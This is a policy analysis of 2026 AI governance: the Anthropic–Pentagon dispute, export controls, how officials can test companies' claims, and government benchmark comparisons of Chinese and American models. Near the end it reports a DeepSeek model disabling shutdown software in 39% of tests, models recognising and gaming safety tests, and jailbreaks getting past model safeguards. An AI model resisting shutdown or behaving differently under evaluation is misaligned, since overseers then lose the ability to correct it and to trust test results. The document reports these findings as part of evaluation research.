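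Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

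### The exemption for open-weight models

In August, White House officials told AI companies at a private meeting that open-weight models, including those from Chinese developers, would be exempt from the voluntary tests Trump ordered in June. Amodei had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said around the same time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role". He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be obsolete within 48 hours. These are arguments against compulsory rules, and they are weaker reasons for leaving one kind of model out of a voluntary scheme.

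A practical reason for the exemption may have been that a voluntary scheme cannot cover Chinese developers that do not apply, and American officials can download and test their models without permission once the weights are published. The exemption makes less sense for American developers, because testing before release matters more when nobody can recall the model.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the opposite advice to Amodei's, arguing that open-weight models were good for the long-term development of AI and helped make it more secure. Both companies stood to gain from their leaders' advice, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Anthropic competes with those models. Other technology companies also objected to restrictions on open models.

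Officials had decided against compulsory reviews well before the August meeting. The June order had made the tests voluntary, and the administration wanted American technology to spread abroad. It therefore probably chose the advice that fit its existing plans, and would probably have left open models alone even if it had not heard from Nvidia.

Anthropic still influenced officials, who accepted much of Amodei's account of the danger even though they rejected his remedy. Bloomberg reported that the administration's safety work accelerated after the company's April warning about Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials had also repeated Amodei's concern that Chinese models broke American rules.

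Bessent has proposed an independent AI regulator that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. The plan resembles one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had met policymakers in Washington in July. Bloomberg described the proposal as partly a response to companies' complaints about improvised reviews, which suggests they persuaded him. But Bessent had also seen the confusion over Fable 5 himself, so he may have reached the same conclusion on his own.

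### The September appeal

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and slower development of the most advanced AI, to give researchers time to understand the dangers. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax". Two days after the essay, he wrote that his presidency was the only guardrail AI needed and that slowing down would help only adversaries such as China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

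The chief executives agreed on less than their endorsements suggested. At a conference on 15 September, Altman and Huang both acknowledged the concerns but argued that companies could pace their work safely without regulation. An official who wanted to avoid new rules could therefore cite OpenAI's Altman, even though Altman had just backed Amodei's essay.

Trump replied before officials could have studied Amodei's evidence closely, and his reply was consistent with his earlier opposition to AI rules and his wish to stay ahead of China. Officials also had political reasons to play down the dangers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the November elections.

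The voluntary accord that leading companies signed later in September gave Amodei part of what he wanted. It provides for safety teams and audits but creates no regulator, so it is much closer to the self-restraint that Altman and Huang had recommended than to the regulation Amodei had requested. Possible causes of the change since Trump called himself the only guardrail include the essay, the attack on Hugging Face and the coming talks with China.

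The administration has since combined voluntary commitments with threats. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview Michael gave to The Information in October, after becoming a vice-chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including Justice Department enforcement. He cited Fable 5 as a precedent, saying that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the model. The company's side disputes that it refused.

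Michael also criticised companies that ask for regulation. He said they ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals will not get there first. His suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would help whoever is ahead when it begins, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Altman and Musk also endorsed the appeal, and a wish to protect a lead cannot explain every endorsement, because their companies and Anthropic cannot all be ahead.

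In November Michael promised that the task force would soon publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. He warned that without a clear framework, "535 legislators" (the voting members of Congress) could write a law that would kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. His objection was therefore to rules written by legislators, and he was willing to use the executive branch's existing powers.

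*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, interprets Michael's threat as possible jawboning, in which officials informally pressure companies to do what the law does not require. It points out that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and that no threshold defines a breach. Under those conditions, a company may sign a voluntary agreement because it is worried about what would happen if it declined.

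### Agreement, access and evidence

Agreement among companies did not overcome officials' opposition in these cases. Two chief executives endorsed Amodei's appeal within days. In the Pentagon dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the associations mainly feared that the government could treat their members the same way, and their support did not confirm that Claude was unreliable in weapons. Companies' shared position matched policy when they asked for more energy for data centres, which the administration already wanted to build.

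A joint request to slow down is stronger evidence than a joint request for energy because slowing down could reduce the companies' sales, though the leading ones might still gain from it.

Access did not guarantee success either. Amodei and Michael negotiated for three months, and Amodei met Hegseth in person, but neither the emails nor the meeting changed the Pentagon's position on the two limits. Anthropic's Tom Brown did better with the Commerce Department, whose officials had a reason to settle. He led the talks that ended the export controls on the company's models, and Lutnick later said that Anthropic had "gotten religion". On 15 September Brown spoke with both Lutnick and Michael about AI safety, but the Pentagon said its position on Anthropic had not changed.

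Nvidia had better access to officials than Anthropic and still lost some decisions. Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales, and the November rule limited Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the rule would affect hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Access may matter most when officials are divided and a company can find the ones who agree with it.

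Evidence affected officials' beliefs more than their actions. Hegseth did not dispute that Claude might be unreliable, and Bessent accepted that Chinese developers had copied American models. Only Trump rejected the account of the danger itself, calling the fears a hoax. Better measurements might not have changed the Pentagon's position, because a model's error rate does not settle whether a company or a general should set limits on its use.

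In all three disputes, a company asked for more restraint than the government wanted. They therefore provide little evidence about whether officials could refuse an industry united against restraint, which is the greater worry for people who fear corporate power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but classes it as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The November chip rule somewhat supports that classification, since officials adopted it against the interests of the world's leading AI chip company.

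### How dependence changes what companies report

A company that needs government contracts and licences has to consider how officials will react to what it tells them. Suppose it finds a fault in its model. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that officials will find out, and the restriction and the penalty for hiding the fault would together cost the company 1.5 times as much as a restriction alone. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore 0.3 × 1.5, or 45% of the cost of a restriction. The company does better by reporting the fault only if the chance that a report will lead to a restriction is below 45%.

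If officials restrict products after 60% of such reports, the company will keep quiet. They can get it to report again by restricting fewer products after voluntary reports or by punishing concealment more heavily. For example, if being discovered did the company three times as much harm as a restriction, the expected harm from silence would be 0.9 times that of a restriction, compared with 0.6 from reporting, and the company would report again. Officials can therefore get more information by threatening to punish companies that hide faults, but may get less if the threat applies to the faults themselves.

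Michael, who is responsible for the government's relations with AI developers and for how they report incidents, said he would use export controls on companies that do not cooperate. This could encourage reporting, but a company cannot easily tell what he would count as cooperation. In June an official blamed the Fable 5 controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the model's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In his memo on the Pentagon case, Michael counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. A cautious company might conclude that it should report faults promptly and stop criticising policy.

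Anthropic's losses give others a reason to be careful about speaking out. The company told the California court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. In a brief to the same court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. The company and its supporters had an interest in stressing the harm, but the government did not dispute that measures like these would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

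The designation and the export controls did not silence Anthropic, which sued within days of the designation and published its appeal for regulation after both had been imposed. At an international technology summit in September, Anthropic's Brown also appeared with Lutnick and made a point of praising Trump's support for data centres. Anthropic needs data centres, so the praise may have been sincere, but officials can learn little when a company praises them soon after they have taken its products off the market. They should give more weight to its criticism, because Anthropic has reason to expect that speaking critically will hurt its business.

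Smaller suppliers may not be able to afford years of litigation or the loss of a major customer. They can still warn the Pentagon that a model is unreliable, but they now have a stronger reason to do so privately, where Congress and a rival's engineers can't examine the claim.

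## How can a government check a company's claim?

An official who hears a company's warning in private may be the only person able to test it. The steps below work best in this order, because data and criticism are of little use until the official knows exactly what the company is claiming.

1. State the claim so that it could prove false, with a named measure, a date and a threshold.
2. Ask what the company gains if officials believe it.
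3. Obtain the data behind the claim, including results the company left out.
4. Run a comparison with other models or chips under the same conditions.
5. Consult someone with opposed interests.
6. Attach a probability to the claim and write it down.
7. Set a date for review.

### A claim that a rival is six months behind

In this invented example, an American developer tells an official in December that the best foreign model is six months behind. The foreign developer offered its model online in October and published the weights in December. For $10, a user can buy one attempt at a task with an American model or five with the foreign one.

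| Model | Released | Coding test | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model A | April | 70% | 30% |
| American model B | July | 78% | 45% |
| American model C | October | 85% | 60% |
| Foreign model, one attempt per task | October online, December for download | 78% | 30% |
| Foreign model, $10 per task | October online, December for download | 85% | 45% |

To measure the gap, the official finds the American model with the same score and counts the months between the two releases.

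| Test and budget | American model with the same score | Gap at online launch | Gap at download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, one attempt | B (July) | 3 months | 5 months |
| Coding, $10 | C (October) | None | 2 months |
| Hacking, one attempt | A (April) | 6 months | 8 months |
| Hacking, $10 | B (July) | 3 months | 5 months |

The company's figure is correct for one of the eight combinations, but the official has to choose the combination that suits the decision. If the official wants to know how long power companies have to prepare before any criminal can download such a model, the hacking test and the December date are the right choices. The budget should be $10 because criminals can try repeatedly. The claim then becomes: "On this hacking test, at $10 per task, no foreign model available for download by 31 December scores higher than the best American model released by 30 June." That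 claim is false, because the foreign model scores 45% and the best American model, A, scores 30%.

The official would not know these scores at the start. Suppose the company wants tighter chip controls. A small gap would make its request urgent, but no gap would suggest that the existing controls had failed. The company could gain from an error in either direction, so the official cannot correct for its bias by adding or subtracting a month. When the official asks for the data, they learn that the company used the hacking test, a single attempt and the October date. The official should also ask which other tests the company ran.

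Government testers then download the foreign model and test it and the American models on the same tasks, some of them unpublished. For an opposing view, the official could ask a business that builds products on the foreign model and wants to keep using it. The business should criticise the test before seeing the results, because afterwards it could object to whichever parts produced results it disliked.

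If the foreign model solves 45 of the hacking test's 100 tasks and A solves 30, there is only about a 1% chance that the foreign model is really no better than A at such tasks. But the model may have memorised some answers, and real networks may differ from the test, so the official might still give the company's claim only a 20% chance of being right. If officials recorded such figures for many claims, they would learn how often each company raises false alarms.

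The review should come within about three months, or sooner if developers in either country release a stronger model. The foreign developer's best public model falls a month further behind each month until that developer releases a new one.

### What government tests of Chinese models found

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran a comparison of this kind, testing three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

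The choice of tests favoured some conclusions. For example, CAISI counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives but reported no such count for any other government. The evaluation also had a political sponsor, the Trump administration, which had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

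CAISI's later work suggests that this setting did not dictate its measurements. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did not support the message that American AI dominates. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them based on the results. In November 2025, it had called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

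CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Both could be accurate reports of different tests. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 solved 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96–100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that requires models to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can train its model for a public test, deliberately or not, so an unpublished test is often better evidence, although nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is fair.

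To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities by finding the values that best fit all the results, then puts them on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in hacking, which a single score doesn't show. The size of the overall gap also depends on how the subjects are weighted, and CAISI weighted its five subjects equally.

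Two later studies show how much the gap depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and V4.

| Chinese model | Who tested it, and on what | American model it resembled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
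| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on its chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, single hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, attack on a simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
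| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, single hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The two governments agreed on GLM-5.2's hacking ability even though they used different tasks, which makes the finding more credible. UK AISI ran fewer tests on networks than on single tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence.

Cost comparisons depend just as much on which models are compared. On tasks that both models reliably solved, UK AISI paid about 45 times as much for Opus 4.5 ($12.50 per task) as for V4 ($0.28). CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and found that V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. CAISI had excluded American models that cost much more per token, so its comparison is little help in estimating what a customer would save by switching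 from an expensive model to V4.

### One model and two headlines

The same result can sound alarming or reassuring, as with Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. According to The Straits Times (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of Anthropic's attempts and Mythos in 14%. The newspaper also reported that NIST, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

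The two findings largely agree, although near-equality with Mythos sounds much worse than a four-month lag. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 four months later, in August.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded that officials could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. They cited an unnamed American developer's comparison with Mythos, along with NIST's work. The evidence supports this conclusion for hacking but is of little use for judging other areas, and CAISI's GLM-5.2 results show that the gap in hacking can be smaller than the gap overall.

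The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, and the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a test of finding flaws in open-source code, code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers known flaws may be much worse at finding new ones, so a high score on old flaws can exaggerate the danger.

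Estimates also change when their methods change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap between Chinese and American models might grow from between three and six months to as many as nine. It cited a ranking in which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. The ranking's publisher had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse, so some of the apparent change came from the new tests.

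### What testing cannot settle

Government testers get the best access to American models only if the companies help. CAISI ran the leading American models without some of their safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a computer looks less able than it is. Ordinary customers cannot switch those safeguards off. Chinese open-weight models are easier to test once they are released, because anyone can download them. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights when the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July. Moonshot's hosting limited the testers to a few evaluations, and K3's overall hacking score came from one benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of them, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

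Small differences between scores are not very reliable. The joint assessment gave GLM-5.2 24% on that benchmark, but CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%. Scores also depend on the test settings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a special prompt from Zhipu.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of a later DeepSeek model by Fangcun, a Chinese safety group. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown.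 Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to know it was being tested, so these rates may not hold in normal use. The problem is greatest for tests of conduct, though a model that holds back can also score too low on a test of ability.

Officials can also fail to use results they already have. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. The joint team, by contrast, published its K3 findings a week after that model's release. CAISI's small staff limits how many models it can test this quickly.

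Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training a model to answer them. Trump's June order allowed some benchmarks in the voluntary review scheme to stay confidential, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). But secret tests can contain mistakes that outsiders would have caught. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing tests once it has replaced them.

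Even a perfect test would not show what a rival state intends to do with a model, or how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer. An official who has not chosen a threshold can accept every measurement and still conclude that the lead is too small.

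### What the law can compel

The legal routes to a company's information differ in what they cover and in what a false answer costs.

| Route | What a government can obtain | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Whatever the company agrees to share | Lost trust, and prosecution under the federal law below |
| EU AI Act | Documents and information for judging whether a general-purpose model complies with the act, and access to the model for evaluation | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
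| California's law on frontier developers | Published safety plans and model reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Whatever employees choose to report | Possible loss of protection for an employee without reasonable grounds |
| US law on false statements | Nothing by itself | Up to five years in prison for a knowing and material falsehood to federal officials |

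The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and it made its first requests that month. It can fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million for one violation. The Commission can also fine a company for negligently giving a misleading answer, whereas American prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false.

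The European and Californian rules mainly concern a developer's own models, so a company that exaggerates a foreign rival's abilities would usually break neither. The US law on false statements covers any subject within a federal agency's responsibilities and does not require an oath, but it is hard to apply to vague claims. In the invented example, the company could defend "six months behind" by pointing to the one combination that gives six months. A false statement about a named test, budget and date would be much harder to defend, so the law is more useful when the government asks a precise question.

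Whistleblowers can reveal that a company ran a test and withheld the result, which lets the government draw inferences from the company's silence. California protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and Egan and colleagues recommended that Congress pass stronger protections for AI whistleblowers.

Congress can also request information from a company's customers. The two House committees requested documents from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to learn why American businesses use Chinese models. Such customers want cheap models, so their interests differ from those of American developers that sell expensive ones.

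Information from China is harder to get. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Zhipu kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases. The EU's powers extend to Chinese developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, but collecting a fine from one with no business there may be difficult.

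### Remedies for bias

The easiest remedy is to publish conflicts of interest. Fangcun, for example, stated that DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. This helps readers decide how much to trust a result, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

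Evaluators who work inside a company can see results before anyone decides which to publish. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at power plants, and moves them after at most seven years so they do not grow too close to the staff. An AI evaluator would need similar independence, including a salary the company does not control, access to failed and abandoned tests, and the right to report to the government without the company's approval. Letting a company's own staff do the checking can go wrong. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faults in a flight-control system whose dangers the regulator had not fully understood. In June, Anthropic promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers, which would give the testers expertise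 but would not make them more independent.

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw the danger that companies would pay for measurement that suits them, which independent funding addresses. Developers could still pay through a compulsory levy, as long as a public body spent the money and no company could reduce its payment after a bad result. Public money brings political pressure instead, as Lutnick's announcement shows. A testing agency could resist some of that pressure by committing to its tests in advance and publishing results on a fixed timetable.

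Governments can also ask a rival team of analysts for a second opinion, but when the United States did this in 1976, the second opinion was worse than the first. Critics had complained, with some reason, that the CIA underestimated Soviet forces. It had forecast too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let outside experts examine the same secret evidence. The best-known panel of this "Team B", led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. Most of its members already believed the CIA was too complacent.

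The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It forecast that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. When the panel found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one secretly.

That last inference violates Bayes' rule. If finding a system would make its existence more likely, failing to find it must make its existence less likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system exists, and that intelligence agencies would detect it 40% of the time if it did. After they search and find nothing, the chance falls to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7), or about 20%. An official can make the same mistake about China by treating every strong Chinese model as proof of danger and every weak one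 as a sign that the best models are secret.

Team B's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks and helped opponents of arms control. The CIA later found that its own estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had generally exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. Team B, which thought the agency's estimates were too low, was therefore the opposite of the critic the agency needed. A government that sets up a rival team to assess Chinese AI should include people who expect less danger as well as people who expect more. It should also ask both sides for forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong.

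### The case against heavier checks

Checking a company's claim can cause harmful delay. If America has a four-month lead over China in AI hacking ability, delaying a release by 30 days for the full review in the June order would use up about a quarter of that lead, assuming Chinese developers did not pause too. The loss is smaller if the review happens while the developer is still preparing the release. A delay can also be worthwhile if testers find a fault that the developer could not repair after release, such as one in an open-weight model.

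Every evaluator is another possible source of leaks. A tester may learn about unfixed software flaws or methods that a rival would pay for, and foreign spies could target the testing agency instead of the developer. Agencies can reduce this risk by examining models on the developer's own computers, but doing so makes them more dependent on the company they are checking.

Stricter checks may also make companies less open. One developer's lawyers had already advised against helping with government risk assessments. A company that expects every disclosure to start an investigation has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down. Egan and colleagues recommend that the government keep information-sharing voluntary for now but prepare a plan for making it compulsory, since they expect companies to share less as the drawbacks of openness grow. The plan would also give companies a reason to cooperate,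 because they would know that sharing would become compulsory if they stopped.

Companies do not object to every check. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about improvised reviews, and they hoped the new scheme would make reviews more predictable. A fixed procedure with a deadline could burden a developer less than an improvised one, even if it required more information.

Checking a claim is also a waste if no result would change the decision. Measuring Claude's error rate, for instance, would not have settled the Pentagon dispute. Officials should focus mostly on checking claims that could change decisions they cannot easily reverse, such as whether to allow chip exports.
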